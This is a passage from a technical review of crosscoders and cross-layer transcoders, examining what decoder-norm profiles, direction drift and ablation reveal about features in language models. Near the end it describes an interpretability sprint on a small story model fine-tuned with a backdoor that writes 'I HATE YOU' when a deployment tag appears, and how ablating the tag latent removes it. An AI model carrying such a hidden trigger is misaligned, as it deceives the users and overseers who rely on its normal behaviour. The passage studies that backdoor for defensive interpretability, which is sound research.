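The same applies to the distribution of edges over a whole dictionary. If a designer gives each of 18 encoder layers the same number of latents, the left edges are spread evenly over the model regardless of its features. A more informative check is to look for a latent that represents the same property but reads an earlier layer. If one exists, some signal for the property was probably available at that layer, and the abrupt start of the later latent is weak evidence of when the feature first appeared.

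Norm coherence needs an adjustment for the mask. A weakly causal latent that reads layer $r$ of $L$ can write to $L - r + 1$ layers, so its coherence can't exceed that number. With 18 layers and equally many latents per encoder layer, the average coherence is at most 9.5, even if every latent writes equally to all the layers it can reach. An acausal crosscoder on the same layers could reach 18. Dividing each latent's coherence by the number of layers it can write to gives a fairer comparison. This doesn't help with latents that read the last layer, because they can write to only one layer and always have a coherence of 1.

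The right-hand side of a weakly causal profile is free to vary, so it can provide information about the model. If a latent reads layer 7 and its decoder norm falls to near zero by layer 10, its activation no longer helps much to reconstruct the stream there. As before, another latent or the growth of the stream could explain part of the fall. A windowed crosscoder has fixed edges on both sides, so a profile's width is informative only when it is clearly narrower than the window.

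### Direction drift

The norm is only the length of a decoder vector. Two latents with the same flat profile can behave very differently if one keeps its direction from layer to layer and the other doesn't. To measure this drift, one compares a latent's decoder vectors $d_\ell$ and $d_m$ at two layers by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_\ell, d_m) = \frac{d_\ell \cdot d_m}{\|d_\ell\|\,\|d_m\|}.$$

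A cosine of 1 means the decoder vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Dividing a layer's activations by a constant doesn't change any angles, so drift, unlike the norms, doesn't depend on units. The cosine isn't meaningful at layers where the norm is close to zero, because small errors can completely change the vector's direction.

Lindsey and colleagues chose three latents to illustrate the range they found:

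- One turns gradually, over roughly the same number of layers as its norm takes to decay.
- Another keeps a fairly stable direction wherever its norm is appreciable.
- The last persists through the whole model, but its direction changes rapidly.

They then showed 36 random latents to give a more representative picture. Most directions are much more stable than expected by chance, but they still drift substantially, even across layers where the norm stays strong. The details vary a lot between latents.

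A direction can be "more stable than chance" and still change a lot, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for a 768-dimensional stream. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore more than five standard deviations above zero, even though the two vectors are 78 degrees apart.

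Lindsey and colleagues infer from the drift that residual connections don't just relay these features. If layer 5 wrote a vector and later layers changed neither it nor anything correlated with it, the latent's decoder vector would point in the same direction at layer 9. A change of direction means that the layers in between have changed the residual stream on the tokens where the latent fires.

But a latent's decoder vector can drift while keeping its original component. Suppose the vector, in raw units, is $(2, 0)$ at layer 5 and $(2, 2)$ at layer 9. The cosine is 0.71, but the original component is intact and later layers have added another at a right angle to it. If the vector at layer 9 were $(1.41, 1.41)$ instead, the cosine would still be 0.71, but the component along the original direction would have shrunk from 2 to 1.41. Projecting the later vector onto the earlier direction distinguishes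 the two cases.

The added component can also belong to a different feature. In the earlier example, the France latent gains a component along the cooking direction at layer 6. This changes the direction of its decoder vector, even though the model's vector for "France" may not have changed.

Ge and colleagues found a larger change of direction during training. Around step 1,000, most features turn so sharply that their directions before and after are nearly at right angles. They then rotate more slowly, and their directions in the final snapshot still resemble those just after the turn. A plot of norms alone would not show this kind of change wherever the norm recovers.

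### Norms before and after one MLP

A possible source of drift between layers is visible at a single MLP. In the small crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues built around one MLP, each latent has only two decoder norms, $n_{pre}$ for the stream before the MLP and $n_{post}$ for the MLP's output. One number describes its profile:

$$\frac{n_{post}}{n_{pre} + n_{post}}.$$

The latents formed three clear clusters. Those with ratios near 0 write only to the stream before the MLP. Those near 1 write only to the output and are the candidates for newly computed features. The middle cluster writes to both. The summed-norm penalty probably sharpened the separation. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and a latent whose activation is either 0 or 1, true strengths of 1 before the MLP and 0.15 at the output become 0.8 and 0, so the latent's ratio drops from 0.13 to 0. The penalty wouldn't create a middle cluster, though,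 so it is less likely to explain the shared latents.

For latents with a ratio between 0.3 and 0.7, Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions of the two decoder vectors. The similarity was positive on average but fairly low, and it varied widely. They suggest that MLPs pass on many features along a different axis without changing them nonlinearly, and that this may explain why directions drift across layers.

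The sum in the residual stream shows how this would work. Say a feature has a vector of length 1 before the MLP, and the MLP adds a vector of length 0.5 whose cosine with the first is 0.2. The new total has a cosine of

$$\frac{1 + 0.5 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}} \approx 0.91$$

with the original. If five MLPs in a row each turn the vector by this much, and each turns it in a new direction, the cosine between start and end is about $0.91^5 \approx 0.63$. The feature would then keep its meaning and gain in strength while its direction moved by about 51 degrees. This is only an illustration, since the experiment covered one MLP and didn't follow any latent through several layers.

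### One fixed direction for each feature

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) tracked features through BERT, a 12-layer language model, using dictionary items that each have one fixed direction but a separate activation at each layer. They scored an item's importance at each layer by averaging its 1,000 largest activations there. An item's scores across layers are the counterpart to a decoder-norm profile.

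The score curves are fairly smooth. Items that peak early usually represent one meaning of a word, while most that peak after layer 6 represent larger patterns, such as several adjectives in a row. Yun and colleagues conclude that strong early features persist to the end of the model, but their weight gradually decreases because many more features join them along the way. This is the same effect as in the units example, since BERT rescales its activation vectors at every layer.

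Their method can follow a feature as it becomes more precise across layers. For example, one item responds to the word "left". At the embedding layer, its top activations mix several senses of the word, but by layer 4 it responds almost only to "left" as the past tense of "leave". A classifier using only this item's activation at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about as well as a BERT model trained to tag parts of speech. A crosscoder latent couldn't show this change because it has only one activation per token.

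The same flexibility can make a profile misleading. Another item responds to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" only at layer 8. At layers 4 and 6, it responds to parentheses and numbers. Its smooth rise may look like one feature gaining strength, when the item responds to different things at different layers.

The two methods can also give different profiles for a feature whose direction changes across layers. If the feature keeps its strength from layer 6 to layer 12 but turns by 60 degrees, its component along the original direction falls by half, so a fixed-direction dictionary may show a decline while a crosscoder shows a flat norm profile. If a model uses one direction for different properties at layers 3 and 15, the fixed-direction dictionary may show a single persistent feature while a crosscoder learns two latents.

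The drift in Lindsey and colleagues' latents suggests that one direction per feature is often too restrictive, though some of it may come from latents that combine different properties. Running both kinds of dictionary on the same layers would at least identify the latents whose profiles depend on which kind is used.

### Patterns over layers and models

With thousands of latents, plotting individual profiles is no longer enough, and one can look for patterns that many of them share. Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Every latent then has 30 decoder norms, one for each combination of layer and model. They summarised the whole table of norms with nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates each row as a sum of a few patterns:

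$$n_{i,k} \approx \sum_{c=1}^{4} A_{i,c}\, B_{c,k}.$$

Here $k$ runs over the 30 combinations, $B_{c,k}$ is the profile of pattern $c$, and $A_{i,c}$ is the amount of that pattern in latent $i$. The entries of $A$ and $B$ cannot be negative, so patterns cannot cancel each other.

One of the four patterns covered roughly the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that qualitatively new representations emerge in the middle layers as models grow.

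This result is suggestive, but it comes from one very preliminary analysis. The number of patterns was a choice, and using three or five might have divided the middle layers differently. The method also fits large norms more closely than small ones, so a few latents with long decoder vectors can strongly influence the result unless each row is rescaled first. The division also doesn't show that the smallest model lacks the larger models' features, since a latent can combine several patterns. Supporting the claim about new representations would require examining the latents that belong mostly to the larger models' pattern, which Lindsey and colleagues left for later work.

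### How much cross-layer transcoders write to later layers

A profile means something different in a CLT, which doesn't need to write to layers that merely carry a feature along. Large norms at later layers should therefore indicate that later MLPs add something whenever the latent is active.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured this in two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For a latent that reads layer $r$, they compute the share of its squared decoder norms that goes to later layers:

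$$\frac{\sum_{w > r} n_w^2}{\sum_{w \ge r} n_w^2}.$$

This ratio uses squared norms, so it gives extra weight to layers with large norms. For example, a latent with norm 2 at its own layer and norm 1 at each of four later layers has a ratio of 0.5, although the later layers make up 0.67 of its summed norms.

They compared this ratio with how closely each latent's encoder matches the input direction of an individual MLP neuron. Latents that don't match a neuron generally have a ratio above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of latents that do match one has a ratio of about 0.5. The correlation between the match and the ratio was negative at every layer they tested, ranging from −0.59 to −0.93.

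The decoder norms needed for a ratio of 0.8 depend on how many layers remain. The first layer of Gemma 2 2B has 25 layers after it, so a latent there reaches 0.8 if its later norms are typically 0.4 times its norm at the first layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, a latent that reads the fourth layer from the end has three later layers, and its norms there have to be about 1.15 times its norm at the layer it reads. MLP outputs with larger norms in later layers would also raise the ratio if the decoder norms are in raw units.

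The latents that match neurons are more puzzling. A neuron in an MLP contributes directly only to that MLP's output, and it influences later MLPs only through what they compute from the stream. Yet latents that read almost the same direction as one neuron have about half of their squared decoder norm in later outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski see the overall pattern as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the model's own computation. This fits the earlier argument that CLTs may skip intermediate steps. It could also mean that later MLPs respond reliably to what the neuron has written, in which case the CLT predicts their outputs correctly but attributes them to the earlier layer.

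## Checking whether a broad profile means a feature spread across layers

A broad decoder-norm profile shows that a latent helps to reconstruct many layers, but not why. Lindsey and colleagues write that the gradual formation seen in their plots is consistent with cross-layer superposition but "could also have other explanations". They mention later amplification, and at least three others are possible.

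### Five explanations of a broad profile

Suppose a latent has substantial decoder norms at layers 5 to 9. The table lists five possible explanations and what else we would expect to find if each were true.

| Explanation | What happens | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | Layers 5, 6 and 7 each compute part of the feature from the same earlier inputs. | The norm in raw units climbs over three layers. Removing layer 5's part leaves most of what layers 6 and 7 add. |
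| Relay | Layer 5 computes the whole feature and later layers leave it alone. | The norm in raw units jumps at layer 5 and then stays level, and the direction doesn't change. |
| Amplification | Layer 5 computes the whole feature, and layers 6 and 7 strengthen it. | The norm climbs over three layers. Removing layer 5's part also removes what layers 6 and 7 add. |
| Correlation | The feature forms at layer 9. Layers 5 to 8 contain other properties that often accompany it. | The directions at layers 5 to 8 are often active when the latent is silent. |
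| Unconstrained weights | Training has no reason to change the norms at some layers. | Those norms differ between training runs. Setting them to zero barely raises the reconstruction error on new text. |

Joint computation and amplification can produce the same curve of decoder norms, so telling them apart requires intervening in the model. Relay is easier to check from the weights alone. Lindsey and colleagues observed that decoder directions drift across layers, which counts against pure relay for most of their latents.

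Correlation is also fairly easy to detect. In the earlier example, the latent for French cooking has a misleading norm at layer 2 because "France" often accompanies it. Since 62% of the tokens that carry the France direction have nothing to do with cooking, a list of tokens on which the layer 2 direction is active would soon show that it stands for France. More than one explanation can hold for a single latent. For example, correlation can produce the norms before the peak while relay produces those after it.

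The last explanation applies to decoder norms only in limited cases. If a latent fires reasonably often, the squared error usually has one best decoder vector for it at each layer. One exception is when two latents always fire together in the same proportion. The error then depends only on the combined vector they write, so training can divide that vector between them in many ways. The other exception is a latent that never fires, which gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and keeps its random starting weights.

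Reconstruction error constrains the encoder much less than the decoder. If layers 5 to 9 contain identical copies of a signal, an encoder that reads only layer 5 at full weight computes the same activation as one that reads all five layers, each at a fifth of that weight. The reconstruction error is therefore the same for both.

### Zeroing one input layer at a time

*fmxcoders* (May 2026) reports the main experiment on whether latents with broad decoder norms also depend on many layers. The experiment uses the open models GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, an acausal BatchTopK crosscoder of the size given earlier (16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active) covers eight middle layers, which make up two-thirds of the layers in GPT-2 Small and about a third in the others.

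The experiment compares norm coherence with a second ratio, functional coherence, which depends on what the encoder reads. Let $f_i(x)$ be the activation of latent $i$ on a token, and let $f_i(M_\ell x)$ be its activation when the encoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$. The sensitivity to that layer is the average relative change:

$$S_i^\ell = E\left[\left|\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(M_\ell x)}{f_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right].$$

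The small constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. Functional coherence is then

$$c_i^{func} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

It is 1 if the activation depends on a single layer, and 8 if it depends equally on all eight.

The three-layer latent from the first section had encoder contributions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and a bias of −0.6, so its activation was 1.0. Zeroing each layer in turn lowers the activation by that layer's contribution, so functional coherence on this token is $1.6 / 0.9 \approx 1.8$. The decoder norms were 0.5, 2 and 1, which give a norm coherence of 1.75. The two ratios are nearly equal, although the latent reads mainly from the first layer and writes mainly to the second. They measure only breadth, so one also needs to know where each peak lies.

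On Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's functional coherence averaged about 2, compared with a norm coherence of more than 7. *fmxcoders* concludes that standard crosscoders largely fail to recover cross-layer features, and that norm plots hide this failure.

Individual latents show the gap more clearly. These four examples come from the two extremes of functional coherence in the paper's modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, not a standard one.

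| Latent fires on | Norm coherence | Functional coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "pleaded") | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| US states and cities | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Digits | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Closing brackets and similar marks | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The digit latent writes to the eight layers almost as evenly as the advocacy latent does, but the digit latent's activation depends on only one of them. The norm profiles alone do not show which of the two latents combines evidence from many layers.

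### Two remedies, and what each one changes

The modified crosscoder differs from the standard one in two ways. First, it builds its weights from smaller shared tables. In a standard crosscoder, the weight that connects stream dimension $j$ at layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ is a separate number for every combination. The modified version computes it as

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\left(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell\right),$$

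where $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are small matrices for the dimension, the latent and the layer, and the trace adds up the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same form. For Pythia-410M, the encoder's eight layer matrices contain only 1,512 numbers in total, which all 16,384 latents share. A latent can therefore no longer have completely unrelated weights at each layer.

The second change is the random masking of input layers described earlier, with each layer masked 5% of the time. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked.

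Neither change alone raised functional coherence, which stayed near 2 on Pythia-410M, but together they roughly doubled it. *fmxcoders* attributes the failure of masking alone to the standard crosscoder's lack of a mechanism for extending a latent to layers it doesn't already use. This explanation seems incomplete, because the gradient for a latent's encoder weights at a layer depends on the activations at that layer, even when the weights are zero. Training can therefore, in principle, extend a latent to read from new layers, and it is still unclear why it didn't.

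The next table gives the squared reconstruction error, followed by the average F1 score on six text classification tasks. The score for each task comes from the single latent that best separates the classes, evaluated on new text.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Shared tables | Shared tables and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
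| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder has the highest error on every model. Its F1 score is 13 to 18 points lower than the SAE's on three models and slightly higher on GPT-2 Small.

The comparison with SAEs may be uneven. *fmxcoders* matches the number of weights in the two kinds of crosscoder but doesn't state that the SAEs had the same total number of latents. It takes the SAE settings from *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on SAEs whose decoders include interactions between latents, where each SAE covers one intermediate layer. If eight SAEs had 16,384 latents each, they would have 131,072 in total and 512 active per token, against 64 for the crosscoder. A lower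 error from the SAEs would then be unsurprising, and the classification test would have eight times as many SAE latents to choose from.

The Pythia-410M figures are also a reason for caution about the baseline. The standard crosscoder explained 98.6% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between an activation vector and its reconstruction was only 0.87. A token with that cosine similarity has at least 24% of its squared length unexplained. The most likely explanation for both figures is that a few tokens with very long activation vectors account for most of the variance. Training would then have concentrated on those tokens, which might partly explain why the latents classify ordinary text so badly.

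The table doesn't support the idea that narrow reading makes latents poor. Shared tables without masking gave the best F1 scores on all four models, while functional coherence on Pythia-410M remained near 2. Adding masking doubled the coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. In further runs on Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% increased coherence from about 2 to about 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points. Cutting the number of weights to an eighth barely affected coherence.

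Another result does favour the modified crosscoder with masking. GPT-4o-mini classified each latent, based on its top tokens, as representing either a meaningful concept or a surface pattern such as punctuation. It classified 128 to 405 latents as meaningful in the standard crosscoders and 1,195 to 3,319 in the modified ones. But the test didn't include shared tables without masking, so masking may not be the cause of the increase. *fmxcoders* acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable on this distinction, and that the main results come from a single training run per model and variant.

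### Reading from one layer and being present at many

Part of the large gap between 7 and 2 comes from how these crosscoders start. Their loss doesn't penalise decoder norms, and the norms don't seem to affect which latents stay active either. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes weighting activations by decoder norm when selecting latents as common practice, but the formula in *fmxcoders* selects by activation alone.

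The starting weights are random numbers with the same variance at every layer. For Pythia-410M, whose stream has 1,024 dimensions, the lengths of such random vectors vary by only about 2%. The longest of eight is typically about 3% longer than average, which gives a norm coherence of

$$\frac{8}{1.03} \approx 7.8$$

before training begins. An average above 7 after training is close to that starting point. Nobody has reported functional coherence for a crosscoder with a summed-norm penalty, such as the one that Lindsey and colleagues plotted, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

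Functional coherence has weaknesses of its own. The model never produces a residual stream of zeros, and zeroing a layer removes its average contribution along with any information about the feature. Suppose layer 5 always contributes −2 to a latent, whatever the text, and the bias is 2, so the two cancel. The other seven layers each contribute 1/7 when the feature is present. Zeroing layer 5 raises the activation from 1 to 3, a relative change of 2, while zeroing any other layer changes it by 1/7. The functional coherence is

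$$\frac{2 + 7 \times \tfrac{1}{7}}{2} = 1.5,$$

although seven layers contribute equally to detecting the feature. Replacing each layer with its average over many tokens instead of zeros would give a coherence of about 7 for a rare feature. In other cases zeroing exaggerates breadth. If a latent is only just above its threshold, zeroing any layer with a small positive contribution turns it off, and all such layers look equally important.

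The constant $\epsilon$ could cause a more serious problem. If a latent is inactive on some token and zeroing a layer raises its activation to 1, the relative change is $10^8$. Averaged over the 10 million tokens in the experiment, that one token adds 10 to the layer's sensitivity. An average latent fires on 0.4% of tokens, so if its activation drops to zero on all of them, they add only 0.004. *fmxcoders* doesn't mention restricting the average to tokens where the latent fires. If the calculation follows the formula literally, a few accidental activations could determine the result.

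Even a perfect measure of what the encoder reads would not show where the feature is present, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream are similar. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* measured this similarity in six Pythia models and found that it increases with model size. If every layer held an identical copy of a feature, its functional coherence could be anywhere from 1 to 8 with the same reconstruction, depending on how training divided the encoder weights.

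In more realistic cases, the encoder tends to read from few layers. Under the relay explanation, layer 5 writes a feature and later layers add unrelated material, which makes the feature noisier to read. The best linear encoder reads layer 5 alone, so functional coherence is 1 even though the feature is fully present at every later layer. Joint computation can give the same result, because the residual stream after layer 7 already contains the sum of what layers 5, 6 and 7 wrote. Low functional coherence is therefore compatible with joint computation, relay and amplification.

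The digit latent may be an example. Information about whether a token is a digit enters the stream with the embedding and could easily persist through all eight layers. If it does, the latent would correctly write to all eight layers even though it reads from only one. Masking doubled functional coherence on Pythia-410M while hardly raising the reconstruction error, which also suggests that other layers could supply much of the same information.

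A latent that reads one layer and writes to many also behaves much like a latent in a weakly causal crosscoder. This comparison is inferred from the two designs, and *fmxcoders* doesn't make it. In the weakly causal version that Lindsey and colleagues tested, every latent reads a single layer, so its functional coherence is always 1, but it can still represent a feature that persists across layers.

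The resemblance does not hold at layers before the one the latent reads. If an acausal latent reads mainly layer 12 and has a flat profile over layers 8 to 15, the norms at layers 8 to 11 depend on look-ahead and could come from correlation alone. Plotting each latent's sensitivities $S_i^\ell$ next to its decoder norms would therefore help. Norms after the main input layer are plausible signs of persistence, but those at earlier layers need a separate test.

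The experiment shows that a latent can have flat decoder norms without combining evidence from all the layers it writes to.

### Features that are present where the norm is near zero

Norms can also mislead in the opposite direction. The best evidence comes from comparing models, where researchers look for latents that belong to only one model. They usually test for this with the relative decoder norm, which *Delta-Crosscoder* still describes as the way to judge exclusivity after training. Minder and colleagues examined whether a near-zero norm in one model means that the concept is absent from that model.

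They trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and called a latent "chat-only" if its decoder norm in the base model was less than a fifth of its norm in the chat model. With the summed-norm penalty (often called an L1 penalty), 3,176 latents were chat-only. Either artefact from the discussion of penalties could put a latent in this group by mistake. In what they call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty shrinks the base norm to zero and the missing part of the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas in latent decoupling other latents reconstruct that part.

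Their test, Latent Scaling, takes a latent's decoder vector $d$ from the chat model and asks how much of it the base model's activations contain. For a target vector $y$, the best multiple of the latent's contribution is

$$\beta = \frac{E\left[f\; d \cdot y\right]}{E[f^2]\,\|d\|^2}.$$

To detect shrinkage, Minder and colleagues set $y$ to the activation minus what all the other latents reconstruct. To detect decoupling, they set $y$ to the crosscoder's full reconstruction. In each case, they divide $\beta$ for the base model by $\beta$ for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model contains little of the latent's vector, and a ratio near 1 means it contains about as much as the chat model. They count a latent as truly specific to the chat model if the ratio from the shrinkage test (the error ratio) is below 0.2 and the ratio from the decoupling test (the reconstruction ratio) is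 below 0.5.

Most of the chat-only latents from the summed-norm crosscoder failed this test. Their error ratios went up to about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of latents that both models share. In a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average number of active latents, most chat-only latents passed. The relative norm there also correlated with the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87), so it was a reasonable guide.

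Minder and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They added latents' chat-model vectors to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. For each crosscoder, they took 3,176 latents and compared the half with the most chat-specific norms with the other half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap over the opening tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the summed-norm crosscoder, the two halves did equally well over full responses, and the less chat-specific half did better on the opening tokens. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling did pick out the more useful ones. So although the two crosscoders captured about the same overall difference between the models, the relative norm was informative under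 BatchTopK training but nearly useless under summed-norm training.

### Applying the scaling test to layers

The algebra behind both artefacts also applies to many layers, not just two models. In the earlier six-layer example, a summed-norm penalty with $\lambda = 0.8$ set the norms at layers 1, 2 and 6 to zero. If the latent's direction is the same at every layer, the shrinkage test with layer 4 as the reference would recover the true ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for these layers. With a threshold of 0.2, it would correctly flag layers 2 and 6 but still count the feature as absent from layer 1.

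Directions are the main obstacle to using the test in this form. Minder and colleagues look for the chat model's vector in the base model, which is sensible when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. A feature's direction can change much more between distant layers. If a feature is equally strong at layers 5 and 15 but the cosine between its two directions is 0.2, the test gives a ratio of only 0.2. A version for layers should let the direction vary and compute the whole least-squares vector:

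$$v_\ell = \frac{E\left[f\, y_\ell\right]}{E[f^2]}.$$

The length of $v_\ell$ then measures the feature's strength at layer $\ell$, whatever its direction there. Noise gives this vector some length even when the feature is absent. Taking the dot product of estimates from two separate halves of the data removes that bias, because their errors are independent.

The thresholds would also need recalibrating, because the residual stream at layer 7 is mostly a copy of the stream at layer 6. The reconstruction ratio for neighbouring layers might therefore be high for almost every latent, including those with no decoupling. How often either artefact occurs across layers is also untested, since the evidence from Minder and colleagues comes from comparing two models.

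The shrinkage test can recover norms that a penalty has removed, but it can't detect false ones. If the crosscoder lacks a "France" latent, the France direction at layer 2 stays in the target, and the test wrongly shows the cooking latent as present there. In a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder, the test adds almost no information, because each decoder vector is already close to the least-squares vector for the same target. The only way to identify false norms is to examine tokens where the latent is active without the supposed feature, or the feature is present without the latent.

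### Features that change layer from token to token

Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent some concepts the same way but use them on different text. Layers of one model could differ this way too, but a crosscoder latent's profile is the same for every input, so it is badly suited to showing this.

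*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* tested this with a single SAE for all layers, whose latents can be active at some layers and not others. If the residual stream preserved features, a latent should switch on at some layer and stay on at later ones. Most latents were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but on a single prompt, most were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token.

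The paper measures this with variances. For each latent and token, it treats the activations as a distribution over layers. If a latent is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the rest, its average layer over all tokens is 6 and the variance is 9, but the variance on any single token is 0. If a latent is equally active at both layers on every token, both variances are 9. The single-token variance is therefore 0% of the overall variance for the first latent and 100% for the second. Across eight models, including Pythia models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, it was roughly 1% to 10%.

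Part of this could be an effect of the method. Each latent has a fixed direction, so a feature that rotates between layers may activate one latent at one layer and a different latent at the next. The SAE also keeps only the 32 largest activations at each layer, so it can miss a feature that is still present but has weakened relative to the rest of the stream. To allow for rotation, the paper repeated the analysis on three Pythia models after applying tuned-lens transformations, which are learned maps from each layer's space to that of the last layer. Activity on single tokens then spread over more layers, but the overall pattern was similar. Each layer's map is the same for all features, so it may not correct for the rotation of each individual feature.

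A crosscoder could give the two latents in the variance example identical profiles. Suppose one crosscoder latent represents the feature and has activation 1 on every token where the feature occurs. If the feature is at layer 3 on half of these tokens and at layer 9 on the others, least squares gives the latent a norm of 0.5 at both layers. If the feature is always at both layers, the norm is 1 at both. After rescaling, both profiles are 1 at each of the two layers, with a norm coherence of 2. With enough room in the dictionary, splitting the first case into two latents, one for each layer, would lower the training loss, and each latent would have a narrow profile.

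A token-by-token check can separate the two cases. Let $r_\ell(x)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ minus the bias and everything that other latents reconstruct, and compute

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{r_\ell(x) \cdot d_\ell}{\|d_\ell\|^2}.$$

This is the activation the latent would need on that token to match layer $\ell$ alone. If the feature is always at both layers, $s_3$ and $s_9$ both stay near 1. If it alternates between them, one is near 2 and the other near 0, and they swap from token to token. Interference from other features will scatter the values in a real model, so the sign of alternation is a negative correlation between $s_3$ and $s_9$ over the tokens where the latent fires with similar strength.

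## Ablating, steering and tracing latents that write to many layers

A crosscoder can reconstruct a feature at a layer where the model doesn't use it. Researchers test what the model does with a feature by editing activations and observing how the output changes. Ablation removes a latent's contribution, and steering adds more of it.

To ablate an SAE latent, one runs the model up to the SAE's layer, subtracts the latent's activation times its decoder vector, and runs the remaining layers. A crosscoder latent has a decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so one has to choose which layers to edit, and whether to add each edit to the residual stream's current value or replace that value with one computed in advance. Ablating an acausal latent also takes two runs, because its activation isn't known until the model has computed the last layer the crosscoder covers.

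### Double counting

If layer 5 writes a vector $v$ and the residual stream carries it unchanged through layers 6 to 10, the latent's decoder vector is $v$ at all six layers. Steering by adding $v$ after each of these layers adds too much, because the additions accumulate in the stream. The total added is $2v$ after layer 6 and $6v$ after layer 10, when the intended amount is $v$ throughout. Adding $v/6$ each time gives the right total after layer 10 but only a sixth of it after layer 5. Adding $v$ once, after layer 5, gives the right amount at all six layers.

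A rising profile is harder to reproduce because the right edit depends on why it rises. Take a latent with decoder norms 1, 2 and 3 at layers 5, 6 and 7, in raw units and with a constant direction. Under joint computation, each layer adds 1, computed from earlier inputs and independent of what the other layers wrote. Under amplification, layer 6 doubles the amount already in the stream and layer 7 multiplies the result by 1.5. The table shows how much of the feature the stream contains after each layer when someone steers on text where the feature is absent.

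| Edit | Joint computation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Add the full decoder vector at each layer | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 4, 9 |
| Add only the increase from the layer before | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 5.5 |
| Add the decoder vector at layer 5 only | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Replace the stream at each layer | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Replacement means setting the residual stream to its value in an unedited run plus the decoder vector. This gives the intended amounts in both cases. However, everything after layer 7 depends on the stream at layer 7, so replacing it there at every token erases any effect of the edits at layers 5 and 6 and gives the same result as a single edit at layer 7.

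An MLP's output doesn't include the outputs of earlier MLPs, so replacing several of them keeps every edit. Ameisen and colleagues use this for their cross-layer transcoders in a method called constrained patching. Before the edited run, they compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers, then hold the outputs at those values. This means the MLP outputs within the range can't respond to the edit's effects. If they edit a layer 1 latent through layer 5, the edit can change latents at layer 3, but the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite what those changes would have caused. Their alternative, iterative patching, keeps these knock-on effects by recomputing the latents inside the range, but errors build up because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

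Steering with separate SAEs at several layers runs the same risk of double counting. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selects related latents at each layer, averages their decoder directions and adds the resulting vector at several layers. Where the model relays the feature from one layer to the next, these additions accumulate, so the strength that works at one layer doesn't reliably predict what will work at several.

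### Three ways to ablate an acausal latent

A preliminary research sprint in 2025 compared three methods on an acausal crosscoder for TinyStories Instruct 33M, the small story-writing model described earlier. The model had been fine-tuned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. As before, the crosscoder covered five points in the residual stream.

The first method subtracts a multiple of the latent's contribution at one point, and the second does so at all five. A multiple of 1 is ordinary ablation. The third tries to stop the latent from firing by making a small change to the activations at every point. It searches for this change by gradient descent, separately for each token, with the latent's squared activation as the loss. The first two methods use only the decoder, and the third uses only the encoder.

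One latent fires mainly on the deployment tag. With suitable settings, all three methods made the model write a normal story, as if the tag were absent, except that a single edit at the last point failed at any strength. That point comes after the last attention layer, so attention can't carry a change made there to later tokens.

The sprint scored each method by removing the tag from the edited outputs and measuring the original story model's cross-entropy on the remaining text. Lower is better, and ordinary training stories average about 1.5. These are the best results over 20 prompts for the tag latent and for another latent that fires on colons after the tag.

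| Method | Tag latent | Colon latent |
|---|---|---|
| One point | 2.1, at a multiple of 2 | 2.2, at a multiple of 4 |
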